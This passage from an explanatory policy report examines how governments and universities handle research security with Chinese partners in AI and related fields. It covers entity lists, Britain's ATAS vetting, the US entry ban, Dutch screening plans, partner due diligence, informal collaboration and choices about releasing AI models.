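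That clarity is partly lost if universities don't know what counts as collaboration. China Daily reports that universities were unsure whether a past job at a listed institution, informal contact or co-authorship alone would fall under the Pentagon's rules. Future additions to the list might also affect existing projects, so universities may avoid Chinese partners that aren't on any list.

A list of named institutions is also a crude measure of risk. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong employ thousands of researchers, in medicine as well as AI, so a ban on either university treats a team analysing chest scans the same as one working on missile guidance. A hostile agency can also avoid the list by renaming an institute or routing money through an unlisted one. Checking the names of direct partners might not have revealed the front organisation that MI5 named in September 2026.

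After the audit results, China's commerce ministry objected on broader grounds. It accused the United States of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing" scientific exchange and of forcing American institutions to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). It also promised unspecified steps to protect Chinese institutions and called the American accusations groundless, but outsiders cannot check that claim while the Pentagon gives no reasons for the entries on its list.

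Hu (2026) made a more specific argument in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (roughly, "NSF's ban on Chinese entities seriously damages US–China scientific cooperation") points out that NSF is using several lists for a purpose they were not made for. The Entity List governs exports, and export law exempts published fundamental research. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies concerns military supply, and the communications regulator's list concerns equipment sold in America. The objection is fair, because the fact that a company should not supply the army does not by itself show that a joint paper with its staff is dangerous. It has much less force against the Section 1286 list, which Congress created for research.

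### The case for review

A reviewer can distinguish research on chest scans from research on missiles, and can let a Harbin lecturer work on one part of a project but not another. Reviewers can also respond to a new front organisation before anyone adds it to a list. This precision matters more in fields where the other country is strong. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, told China Daily that Chinese groups lead the world in many aspects of making and measuring quantum materials, and that losing direct contact with them would harm his own science. AI researchers can make a similar argument, because so much of the leading work in their field now comes from China.

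Review costs more and takes longer. It depends on honest disclosure, and two reviewers may reach opposite decisions about similar projects. Some safeguards are also weak, because a university can restrict access to a file more easily than it can control what colleagues tell each other over a year of joint work.

NSF's change of policy does not show that review fails. TRUST was two years old and had started with a pilot in one field. NSF justified the change by saying that the government had already judged the listed entities, which does not address whether safeguards had worked in particular projects.

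Bans and case-by-case reviews suit different kinds of partner. The Section 1286 list includes the Rocket Force Engineering University, which trains officers for China's missile force. A ban makes sense there because reviewing each project would take a lot of work and rarely change the decision. For a large civilian university, a listing would work better as a trigger for review, with a deadline so that applicants are not left waiting. The government should also give at least a general reason for each entry, so that reviewers know which departments and subjects to worry about. Review would be slower than NSF's ban and would require officials who understand AI, who can be hard to recruit on government pay.

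### Work that federal grants do not pay for

If NSF turns the robotics professor down and a warehouse company pays for the project instead, the government keeps its money out of the partnership but doesn't keep any knowledge in the country. The lecturer in Harbin still writes the same software and learns the same things, and export law exempts the results if the team is free to publish them and does so.

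NSF's planned rule on outside posts and support would close a small part of this gap by covering senior researchers who hold an NSF grant. Foreign money is a larger part of the gap. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (2026) reports that American universities take millions from entities on government watch lists, and that the State Department is cracking down on this funding. Company laboratories, which build most of the leading models, are the largest part because they have no grant to lose.

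Strict funding conditions could leave a government knowing less about researchers' foreign ties. Researchers have to declare these ties when they apply to NSF, but if they move a project to private funding to avoid the conditions, they may not have to declare them to any agency.

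## Security vetting of students and researchers

*Research vetting* is a government security check on a person before they are admitted to a course, post or project. It applies whoever is paying, whereas funding conditions apply only when a researcher wants public money.

Immigration control decides who may enter a country and for how long, mostly without regard to what they will study. On 16 July 2026, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that student and exchange visas would last at most four years. The government cited visa fraud and national security (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*), but the limit applies regardless of field. American doctorates often take longer than four years, and one Chinese student who had been planning a doctorate in computer science in the United States said the rule left him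 facing a dilemma (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*).

Vetting of students and researchers concerns unclassified work, much of which they will publish, and officials decide largely on paperwork. By contrast, a security clearance allows someone to handle classified information. Clearances go mostly to citizens, and officials may interview the applicant and people who know them.

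### Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Britain vets foreign students and researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Its legal basis, *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS*, gives the scheme's purpose as preventing transfers of knowledge that could help programmes for weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology.

The university first gives the applicant a code for the subject. The subjects listed for research degrees and research posts include AI, computer science, mathematics, zoology and astronomy. Only seven subjects are listed for taught master's degrees, including physics and aerospace engineering, and none is in computing. A doctorate in AI can therefore require a certificate, but a taught master's in AI does not.

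Whether the applicant needs a certificate then depends mainly on nationality. Citizens of 38 countries are exempt: the 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The requirement covers Indians, Brazilians and Israelis as well as Chinese and Iranians. Dual nationals can rely on an exempt passport if their British visa is linked to it.

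ATAS covers jobs only at employers that are also licensed to sponsor foreign students. Company laboratories, unlike universities, usually don't have this licence, so ATAS doesn't cover much of the industry that builds the leading models.

The applicant then fills in a free online form. *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, guidance from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), requires applicants to list their past studies, jobs, publications, sources of funding and two referees, and to explain any gaps in employment. Doctoral students must also name their supervisor and describe their project. Officials compare the answers with academic and official records. They treat unexplained inconsistencies as false information, which leads to refusal.

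The foreign ministry runs the scheme, and the government's Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre issues the certificates. A decision takes at least 30 working days, and there is no fast track. Students whose research proposal changes must apply for a new certificate within 28 days. This is awkward in AI, where a single new preprint can change the direction of a doctoral project.

A refused applicant must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same research at the same university, but can apply for a different course or university immediately. Applicants appeal by emailing the team that runs the scheme. The guidance sets out no grounds or deadline for an appeal and does not mention reasons for refusal or an independent tribunal. An applicant can also seek judicial review, but the court considers whether the decision was lawful, not whether the applicant was a risk.

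### The American entry ban

The United States screens by both nationality and affiliation. In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese citizens from entering for graduate study or research if they have links to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. This strategy uses civilian technology for military ends. The links can be past or present, and include study, employment and funding. Undergraduates are exempt. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the order.

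The Biden administration kept the ban, which lasts until a president ends it. American policy on Chinese students more generally has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, but within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome.

Student visas for Chinese nationals have fallen by about a third from their 2024 level, according to figures quoted in *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026), a post on a conservative blog. The figures cover every subject and also depend on how many people applied, so they don't show how many people the 2020 ban kept out.

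### The Dutch screening bill

The Netherlands has spent four years trying to write a vetting law that does not single out foreigners. In 2022 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, announced screening for researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. The bill the government opened for public consultation in April 2025 covered anyone with access to sensitive technology at a Dutch research institution, including technical support staff. Officials expected about 8,000 checks a year.

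On 11 June 2026 Rianne Letschert, by then the Dutch education minister, told parliament that this broad screening was not feasible. Her letter, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), assessed the bill against three tests and concluded that it failed all three.

The first was effectiveness. The bill did not identify precisely enough where screening was needed, so officials might have checked far more people than necessary. It also covered universities but not the companies that work with them. Letschert pointed out that screening achieves little if the government has checked only some members of a joint project and all of them can see the sensitive technology.

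The second test was whether officials and universities could carry out the law. Universities were supposed to designate the units where screening would apply, but government lawyers found that they would have to publish those decisions. Publishing them would have given foreign intelligence services a list of the most interesting laboratories. Letschert wanted to give the task to the government instead, but it had too few people who understood both the latest research and the security risks.

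The third was proportionality. Screening intrudes on private life, so Letschert wanted to reserve it for the gravest risks, where milder measures would not work.

The governing parties had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU, which would have reduced the number of people screened. Letschert wrote in a letter that this was legally untenable. Pascoe (2026), in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*, reports that Dutch courts had already found it discriminatory to exclude Iranian researchers from projects that might involve missile technology.

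The government is now studying a narrower law. *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), in the Radboud University magazine Vox, reports that Letschert wants a shorter list of sensitive technologies and may leave out students. She is also considering making universities run their own access policies instead. She hopes to report to parliament in spring 2027.

A law limited to researchers would not cover some contested cases. Leiden University plans to bring in mathematics undergraduates from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which reportedly has close ties to the Chinese army, and the first 200 might arrive in 2029. Bergshoeff (2026) reports in *Kennisveiligheid* that some Leiden staff object because students sometimes work with sensitive data. The university could still address this concern by restricting access to the data.

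### China's limits on departure

China has long limited foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean account of Bloomberg's coverage. Since early 2026, the authorities have also restricted travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now need permission too, even for short trips. Its sources were unnamed, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The wider policy is public, and on 15 September China introduced rules that allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel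 curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A Kyodo report, carried in Thai by RYT9 as *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, says the rules also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, but that it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

An exit ban keeps an expert's knowledge in the country only if the expert hasn't already left. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. China could then lose some of the people it most wants to keep.

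### The researchers whom vetting affects

Vetting affects a large part of the scientific workforce. About 45% of doctorate-level science and engineering workers in the United States were born abroad, and the OECD reports that international students make up at least 40% of new doctoral graduates in Britain, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, New Zealand and Switzerland. Many of these students come from China, particularly in the English-speaking countries. Doctoral students and other early-career researchers do much of the laboratory work, so delays in admitting them can hold up a whole project.

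Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency, a research group, told MPs on 9 June 2026 that Chinese nationals now outnumber British nationals among postgraduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial, UCL and Edinburgh combined. He based this on official student statistics, and it was the first year this had happened, according to the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The comparison covers all postgraduates, so it is a weaker guide to who does the research than a count of doctoral students would be.

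Dunning saw a security risk in this dependence, because universities do not fully understand who they are tied to. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, added that Chinese students' fees give universities a reason not to offend China. But the same figures show how much a university could lose if vetting became slow or arbitrary.

Ben Moore, who spoke for universities at the hearing, described one such loss. Large British companies were sponsoring a research project that relied on two Chinese doctoral students, "apparently the only people in the world who could contribute". The government took more than six months to decide whether the university could recruit them, and the industrial partner withdrew. Moore did not name the university or the field, or tell MPs what the government decided. It is hard to believe that nobody else in the world could do the work. Still, the delay was more than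 four times the six-week minimum given in ATAS guidance, and a company with a product schedule could reasonably have given up.

Moore said that universities could accept a refusal if it was based on evidence and came quickly. He blamed delays on a shortage of scientific experts in government, which Letschert also found in the Netherlands. Hiring more administrators would not solve the problem, because vetting requires someone who understands what the student will learn.

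### Why most flagged applicants would be innocent

Even a well-run check will mostly flag innocent people if real threats are rare. A hypothetical scheme has 20,000 applicants, of whom 20 are a real risk. If the check catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 18 people who are a real risk and 999 who are not.

It stops 18 of the 20 and misses two. It also flags 5% of the other 19,980 applicants, which is 999 innocent people. The chance that a flagged applicant is a real risk is therefore

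18 / (18 + 999) ≈ 1.8%.

An official who refuses everyone flagged by the check will wrongly refuse about 55 people for each person they refuse correctly. This is the *base-rate* problem. When few people in a group pose a risk, even a small error rate among the rest produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows, in rounded figures, how some changes would affect the result.

| Change to the hypothetical check | Risks stopped | Risks missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are a risk |
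|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2 | 999 | 1.8% |
| Catch all 20 risks | 20 | 0 | 999 | 2% |
| Wrongly flag 0.5% instead of 5% | 18 | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| Give flagged applicants a second, independent check of the same accuracy | 16 | 4 | 50 | 24% |
| Check only the 2,000 applicants for the most sensitive projects, assuming they include 15 of the 20 risks | 14 | 6 | 99 | 12% |

Catching more of the dangerous applicants barely changes the odds that a flagged person is dangerous. Reducing false alarms raises those odds much more, and a second check is a good way to do that. It would mean about 1,000 expert reviews a year, which would take roughly five full-time reviewers at a day per case. The benefit depends on the second check being independent. If both reviewers rely on the same forged CV, they will make the same mistake.

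Forgery is a serious problem for any check based on documents. RAND Europe, a research institute, found in a report for the Dutch education ministry that applicants can easily leave a military project or a suspect university off a CV. Some also forge diplomas, and this is hard to detect if a foreign government helps. It is therefore optimistic to assume that vetting would succeed 90% of the time against an intelligence service, especially since the service can choose someone with a clean record.

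Bergshoeff reports that RAND Europe recommends that universities and governments share more information and check people at several points instead of once. Later checks can detect a new employer or funder. They would also help when a researcher already in the country informally starts writing papers with a friend in China, a gap that Dunning described to MPs. But repeated checks add false alarms. An innocent person who faced three independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have about a 14% chance of being flagged at least once. Checking again when something relevant changes makes more sense than repeating the whole process every year.

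A university could also respond to a flag by limiting a student's access instead of refusing the student. For an AI project, it could let a doctoral student start on published models and withhold access to unreleased weights until an expert had reviewed the case. An innocent student would then lose some time instead of a career, but this would work only if the university could separate the sensitive files from the rest.

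Nobody knows how many of the people refused by security vetting were dangerous. Dutch universities' own checks stop hundreds of placements a year, according to research by the broadcaster NOS that Pascoe cites, but that total does not separate dangerous applicants from harmless ones. Refused applicants never get the chance to prove the decision wrong, so a vetting office can operate for years without learning its error rate. It could learn something about that rate by having a second team judge a sample of past cases without seeing the original decisions.

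### Nationality, affiliation, funding and project

Nationality is the easiest criterion to use, because a passport is harder to fake than a CV. It can also reduce the number of checks. Suppose 5,000 applicants in the hypothetical scheme, including 18 of the 20 real risks, come from one country. Checking only those 5,000 would stop about 16 risks and flag 249 innocent people, instead of the 999 flagged by checking everyone. Refusing all 5,000 would stop 18 risks but turn away 4,982 innocent people. The example gives some support for checking people because of their nationality, but very little for refusing them because of it.

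The objection is that such a rule burdens people because of their citizenship, which they did not choose and which does not show what they intend to do. The China Initiative, a US prosecution programme that ended in 2022, drew a similar complaint. A rule that applies to everyone may not remove the problem, since officials can still scrutinise some applicants more closely than others. The Dutch academy of sciences, KNAW, and the research funder NWO welcomed the plan for narrower screening but warned that it could still lead to unintended discrimination, according to Vox magazine.

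Security services reply that the threat is not spread evenly across countries. The Dutch intelligence service, AIVD, warned again in 2026 that China deliberately sends students and scientists to the Netherlands to acquire knowledge and technology. A government also has more power over its own citizens, particularly if their families still live there. This is a good reason to consider pressure from a foreign state, but nationality is a poor measure of it. A naturalised Dutch citizen with parents in Tianjin may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. A foreign service can also use a nationality-based rule to work out which nationalities to recruit. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist who hid a contract with a Chinese university, would need no ATAS certificate, because Americans are exempt.

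*Affiliation* is a better guide to risk than nationality. A current post at a military university may come with duties to report or return, which is much more worrying than a first degree taken there at 18. Vetting officials should treat the two differently, although the American order can cover both. However, affiliations are easier to hide than a passport, and broad ones don't reveal much. Dunning estimated that British universities employ at least 1,000 members of the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted them to declare their membership as a possible conflict of interest, not to lose their jobs, which seems sensible because membership is a weak signal of risk.

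Funding can come with obligations that do not appear on a CV. In 2023 Chinese doctoral students on scholarships told Delta, a news site at Delft University of Technology, that they had to report their progress to the embassy, though they did not take the requirement very seriously. Officials can ask to see a scholarship contract and judge its terms. A student who has agreed to report on unpublished work deserves closer questioning than one who must only confirm their enrolment.

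Vetting should start with the project, because it determines what the applicant could take. It is also the hardest criterion for an applicant to falsify, since the university controls the work and the access. Vetting should then consider affiliation and funding only if the project offers something valuable that isn't already public. At that point, nationality could prompt questions about pressure from a foreign state, but it should not decide the case.

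Under the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), officials consider an applicant's research project only if the applicant's nationality is not exempt. A Chinese citizen therefore needs a certificate for a British doctorate in AI, even to research an open method for reading chest scans. An American can start a doctorate on drone navigation without a certificate, even while holding a paid post at a Chinese military university.

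## Checking research partners: universities and government advice services

Security vetting covers people who come to work or study at a university, but not partners who work with its staff from abroad. Universities check these partners through *due diligence*, which examines their ownership, funding and military links before a collaboration begins. In Britain the university does the checking and usually decides whether to go ahead. The government can overrule it only where a law applies, such as export control.

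### From the first email to a signed agreement

Suppose a computer scientist at a British university builds image-recognition models small enough to run inside a camera. A professor in Chengdu emails to suggest a two-year joint project. A Chinese camera company would pay for it, and two of the professor's doctoral students would visit Britain.

The scientist first tells the university's research office. At the University of Bath, researchers use a checklist to spot export control problems, and a Trusted Research Manager answers their questions. Staff also look for these problems in ethics applications, according to Topley's *Why Trusted Research Matters Now*.

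The office then searches restricted-party lists for the professor, the laboratory, the Chinese university and the company, and traces the company's shareholders to the final owner. It also checks the professor's recent papers for co-authors at military institutes and acknowledgements of defence grants. Ben Moore of the Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive British universities, told the Business and Trade Committee in June 2026 that universities use software for these searches and that some also search the Chinese internet. A laboratory may describe its defence work only on the Chinese version of its website.

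The office must also examine the project. It asks whether the British team would send listed technology abroad, which would need an export licence, and what else the partner would receive, such as unpublished code.

Suppose that the professor holds no military post but has written two papers with a weapons institute, and that a state defence conglomerate owns 30% of the camera company. Either finding would be a good reason to escalate the case. The office can ask government advisers and the security services whether they know more. According to Moore, most universities now have a China or international risk group, and staff pass risky cases up to senior managers. The managers weigh the scientific benefit against possible military use, theft of intellectual property, danger to individuals and the university's values. Moore acknowledged that their view of the benefit is subjective.

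The managers can refuse the project, approve it or ask for changes. They might consider three changes here:

- **Narrower scope.** The team could study crop disease instead of moving vehicles. This protects less in AI than in many fields, because an engineer can often retrain a model for crops to recognise vehicles. It would be safer to leave out the technique for shrinking the model, if that is the part an army would want.
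- **Separate data.** Both teams could use public images for their joint experiments, while the British team keeps its own recordings and unreleased weights on a server that the partner cannot reach. The university can enforce this limit and log any attempt to break it.
- **No visits.** The students could stay in Chengdu, which keeps them off the laboratory's network. They would still learn from video calls, though less, and the British team would lose two pairs of hands.

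The university could also turn down the company's money and pay for a smaller project itself. The agreement should record the limits, protect the right to publish, and require the partner to report any change of owner or funder. Somebody has to check during the two years that the partner is following it.

An office that checks research partners carefully can still miss the ultimate funder if a professor's money comes through a front organisation like the one MI5 named in September 2026.

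### Who can forbid a partnership

British universities get their general guidance from Trusted Research, a campaign that began in 2019. It is run by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on protecting infrastructure and other likely targets. The campaign suggests questions to ask about partners and ways to limit what they can access, but NPSA cannot forbid a collaboration.

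The Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), a unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that advises universities on particular cases, cannot either. The Russell Group says it has regional offices. DSIT's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China* (2025) counts more than 3,800 "engagements" with over 155 institutions between March 2022 and November 2025, or roughly 1,000 a year for the whole country. Reviewers at the Texas A&M University System alone assess 20 foreign engagements a week, which is about as many a year, although the two totals may not count the same kind of work. DSIT's figure does not show how often the advice changed a decision.

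Ministers can block deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. An investor who wants more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. The rule covers *spin-outs*, companies that universities create to sell their research, and applies to British investors as well as foreign ones. Ministers can also examine the sale or licensing of intellectual property. They first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

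The Act concerns control over companies and assets, so it does not apply when two academics simply write a paper together. When the Act took effect, HEPI (2022), a higher education think tank, identified such informal collaborations as a gap.

The United States and Canada also have advice bodies for universities. NSF announced the SECURE Center in July 2024, after Congress ordered it to create an organisation to share information on research security. NSF planned to spend $67 million over five years. The University of Washington leads the centre, and Texas A&M leads a related team that analyses data. Universities help to design the tools and training, which probably makes them easier to use. However, the centre is not an intelligence service and cannot tell universities what classified files contain.

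Canada put its Research Security Centre inside Public Safety Canada, the federal security ministry. The centre's regional advisers help universities assess partners. The federal granting agencies can also send a worrying application to national security officials for assessment and advice, but the agency decides whether to fund the project.

| Body or law | Who runs it | Can it forbid a partnership? |
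|---|---|---|
| Trusted Research (UK) | NPSA, part of MI5 | No, it gives general guidance |
| RCAT (UK) | Science ministry | No, it advises on cases |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | Ministers, through a Cabinet Office unit | Yes, for deals that give control of companies or assets |
| SECURE Center (US) | Universities, with NSF money | No, it shares information and tools |
| Research Security Centre (Canada) | Security ministry | No, but a granting agency can refuse the money |

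Researchers are more likely to bring a doubtful case early to an advice body without powers, because it cannot cancel their project. However, a determined university can ignore the advice. Funding conditions can then stop some projects, but not those that need no grant.

### What MPs heard in June 2026

Three witnesses told the Business and Trade Committee on 9 June 2026 that British universities had become much more careful about formal partnerships. Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency, which often criticises such links, said that the universities no longer joined huge programmes with the Chinese military.

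Dunning nevertheless had a list of recent papers on subjects such as coordinating drone swarms, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. When Charlie Maynard, an MP, asked how this fitted with Moore's account of thorough checks, Dunning saw no contradiction, because universities check partnerships that involve money or a signed agreement, but academics also work informally with colleagues in China. Moore agreed that collaboration without university oversight was a "massive risk".

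Dunning's own organisation is less reassuring about formal partnerships elsewhere. Its report *One Network, Two Systems* describes the British framework as advisory, fragmented and focused on individuals rather than institutions. Its main example is a joint teaching institution run by Queen Mary University of London and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The joint institution has produced more than 9,600 graduates and 465 co-authored computer science papers. According to the report, many of its Beijing staff also do research designated for defence. That is a good reason to examine the partnership closely, but it does not show how many of the papers had a military use.

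The main disagreement at the hearing was over money. Moore wanted about £100 million over three or four years for university security teams, and pointed to Canada, where the government gives universities money reserved for managing these risks. Canada's 2022 budget set aside C$125 million (roughly £70 million) for this over five years. Moore said the funding had let Canadian teams grow from one person to groups with Mandarin speakers who can trace the owners of a partner's owners. Christopher Smith of the funder UKRI replied that security was an "absolute obligation", so universities had to prioritise it within their budgets. He doubted that Britain should copy Canada exactly, since the two countries have different numbers of universities, and warned that more regulation could slow decisions further.

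Moore and Smith both have a point, but both also have a financial interest, since Moore represents the universities that would receive the money and Smith's organisation might have to provide it. A duty alone would not give universities the money to hire a Mandarin speaker, and a small university may see too few difficult cases to justify hiring one. Several universities could share a team, which would cost less than giving each its own. According to Topley, the European Commission plans something similar, a due diligence platform for international collaborations. A shared platform would also save universities from each investigating the same laboratory, though a mistake in the platform's files would mislead all of them.

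Justin Madders, an MP, told the hearing that the computer scientist Wendy Hall had found British rules restrictive when she looked at using open Chinese models. Moore, who is not an AI expert, could not confirm this, but said that officials mostly judge individual activities rather than ruling out whole technologies. A partner check is of little use here, because a researcher can download a model and run it on a university computer without sending anything to its developer. The university should instead check whether the software is safe to run.

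### The committee's report of November 2026

The committee, by then renamed, published its conclusions on 2 November. According to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026), it found that on research collaboration the British security system "lacks agility and speed" and forces cautious universities to pass up potentially valuable projects. The MPs argued that a better-resourced system would let universities build lucrative links with China without compromising national security.

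The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026) therefore recommends more resources for research security as one way to stop sensitive technology reaching China. It also criticises the government for pursuing closer relations with China without finalising its audit of the relationship or publishing a strategy. The committee wants ministers to say which economic dealings with China are off limits, which are acceptable with safeguards and which are unrestricted. It wants them to base these decisions on both threat assessments and an analysis of costs and benefits.

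The finding about lost projects is plausible. Moore had given the committee an example in June, when a company withdrew while officials considered two doctoral students. But the size of the loss is unknown, because nobody can count the projects that universities never proposed. More staff would shorten the wait. Clear categories might help even more, because universities could approve the easy cases themselves. AI would be hard to categorise, since hospitals and armies can use the same methods, so the government would have to sort individual projects rather than whole fields.

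Neither change would reach a collaboration that nobody submits for a decision.

### Collaboration that no office sees

A doctoral student in Edinburgh gets a message from a former classmate, now at a military-linked university in Harbin, who cannot get a piece of code to run. The student fixes it. They exchange ideas for a few weeks, try them on public data, and decide to write a paper. They need no grant, contract, visa or visit. The university may not learn of the project until the preprint appears, and it may never learn of it.

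Informal collaboration is unusually easy in AI research. A chemist may need a colleague's laboratory, but two AI researchers can do useful work with laptops, a shared code repository and some rented computing power. They may not know who the other is, because many people contribute to open-source software under a username. Smith told MPs that the hardest thing for an institution is knowing who is talking to whom in the early stages of an idea.

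Most of these conversations do no harm, and many produce good science. Export law still applies if the student sends listed technology to Harbin, but only the student can notice when this happens. The obvious ways for universities to reduce this gap in oversight are training, monitoring publications and a duty to report.

**Training** is already common. It is mandatory for all researchers at Bath, and Moore said that some universities now raise the subject at monthly departmental meetings. An hour a year for 3,000 researchers takes 3,000 hours of their time, which is manageable. Training could help the Edinburgh student, who may not know that the Harbin university works for the army.

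It is less likely to persuade a famous professor who has brought in millions of pounds. Moore said that such academics ask for real examples of harm, and that universities could offer only anonymised, hypothetical American cases. Universities had been asking the government for a while to declassify some examples. *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, a commentary by the defence think tank RUSI, also complains that warnings lack powerful examples. MI5's September alert was an improvement because it named an institute and its subjects of interest, but it did not describe the harm any one project had done to Britain. Smith suggested looking at Dunning's list of papers again in ten years to see whether greater awareness had shortened it. That would be a fair but slow test of training, and a shorter list might also mean that researchers had stopped naming their partners.

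**Monitoring co-authorship** would produce results sooner. Dunning called the drone papers "very easy to find", so a university could find similar papers by its own staff. Suppose they publish 5,000 papers a year and 100 have a co-author at a listed institution. Reviewing those 100 at two hours each would take one person about five weeks.

The review would come too late to protect the published work, but it could lead to a conversation before the next project. It would miss unpublished help, partners who use another affiliation and most hidden funders. Short visits and brief appointments are also hard to detect. Digital Science, a company that sells research databases, reported in October 2026 that short-term ties may fall outside American disclosure rules, which suggests that publication records can reveal links that researchers never had to declare. Monitoring should lead to a conversation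 rather than a disciplinary case, because two people named on a forty-author paper may never have spoken to each other.

A **duty to report** could reveal a collaboration before any paper exists. The staff time it takes depends almost entirely on how the university words it. If 3,000 researchers each report five new foreign contacts a year, and each report takes half an hour to write and read, the reports take 7,500 hours a year, more than four people's full-time work. Staff would soon stop reading them carefully. A narrower duty might cover joint work with a listed institution, and any transfer abroad of unpublished code, data or weights in a sensitive field. If that produced 300 reports a year, they would take 150 hours.

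A researcher who intends to deceive the university will not file a report, but the university could then punish the concealment itself, as with funders' disclosure rules. The duty would burden researchers who trained in China more, because they have more friends there and would file more reports than colleagues doing similar work with partners elsewhere. Applying the duty to every country, and making clear that a report is not an accusation, would reduce that unfairness but not remove it.

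A sensible university would train everyone, use monitoring for listed institutions and apply the narrow duty to unpublished material. Dunning also suggested a cheaper measure: universities should do more to include Chinese scientists, many of whom are socially isolated, according to people he spoke to on campuses. A student who trusts a supervisor is more likely to mention an odd request from home.

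### Who should pay for a wrong decision

A university can mistakenly approve a project that helps a foreign army, or refuse one that would have done no harm. The government often has the best information about the risk of helping a foreign army, but the university makes the decision and bears many of the consequences.

The university also has financial reasons to accept a Chinese partner. *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026) found that British universities recovered only 67% of their research costs in 2023/24, down from 72% in 2016/17. The shortfall grew from £3.9 billion to £6.2 billion. A Chinese partner that pays its share is therefore attractive, and Times Higher Education made this link in a 2026 headline, *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes*. Checking partners adds to the costs, and RUSI argues that this burden falls disproportionately on universities, which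 have to follow ambiguous guidance and pay to carry it out.

A university can rationally approve a project that is bad for the country, even when it knows the true risk. In an invented example, a project is worth £300,000 to a university and carries a 2% risk of serious military use, which would cost the university £2 million in lost grants and reputation and the country £50 million. The university goes ahead because its expected loss is only 2% of £2 million, or £40,000. The country's expected loss is £1 million, far more than the project is worth. If the university lacks the government's intelligence and puts the risk at 0.1%, its expected loss falls to £2,000 and it has even less reason to refuse.

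Heavier penalties would change the university's answer, but they can also make it too cautious. Jones (2026) reports in *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder* that the September alert warned universities they risked prosecution if they continued working with the named institute. That warning is reasonable for a named institute, but a manager who fears prosecution over institutes that nobody has named will refuse harmless projects too.

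Giving every decision to the government would not solve this. Officials often know less about the science than the university does, and the delays in vetting people suggest that their decisions might be slow. They also have their own reason to be cautious, since they may face an inquiry if they approve a project that leads to a leak but will probably hear nothing more if they block a harmless one.

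A better arrangement would make each side responsible for what it knows. The university would have to disclose the project fully and check what it reasonably could. The government would have to give written answers on hard cases by a deadline, even if it gave only a conclusion and kept its source secret. A university would be protected from later blame if it followed the answer, but not if it hid facts or ignored a warning. If officials missed the deadline, a low-risk project could start, but one involving unreleased model weights or a military partner would have to wait.

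The government should also bear some of the cost when it blocks an investment. Moore told MPs that when ministers block a Chinese investment, the research sometimes goes undeveloped because no British investor steps in. He wanted the government to consider funding such work itself. Compensation should not be automatic, because a university could then propose a risky deal in the hope of a payment. But a duty to consider domestic funding would make officials examine what would be lost by a refusal, and it would allow some useful research to continue.

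Universities would rarely defy written warnings, so an advice service that issued them could in practice forbid partnerships without the legal limits and rights of challenge that come with a formal power. Universities would need a way to request a review by people who are cleared to see the intelligence and did not write the original advice.

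## Deciding what to publish and protecting what is withheld

A research team can pass every check on its funding, members and partners and still post a file online that helps a foreign army. Export law rarely prevents this, because it exempts published research. The team, or someone reviewing its work, therefore has to decide what to release and protect whatever it holds back.

### Choices between full release and secrecy

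Suppose a university team trains an AI model that finds security flaws in the software controlling water pumps. Water companies could use it to fix those flaws, but saboteurs could use it to plan an attack. The team can publish part of its work and withhold the rest.

| Choice | What it protects | Can the team reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the paper, code and weights | Nothing | No, because other people keep their copies |
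| Delay publication | Everything, until the release date | Yes, until that date |
| Publish the paper without the code or weights | The finished tool, though others may rebuild it | It can release more later, but cannot withdraw the method |
| Offer access through a monitored interface | The weights | Mostly; it can block users or close the service, but users keep the answers |
| Share the files with approved researchers | The files, if every recipient is careful | Partly; it can demand deletion but can rarely verify it |
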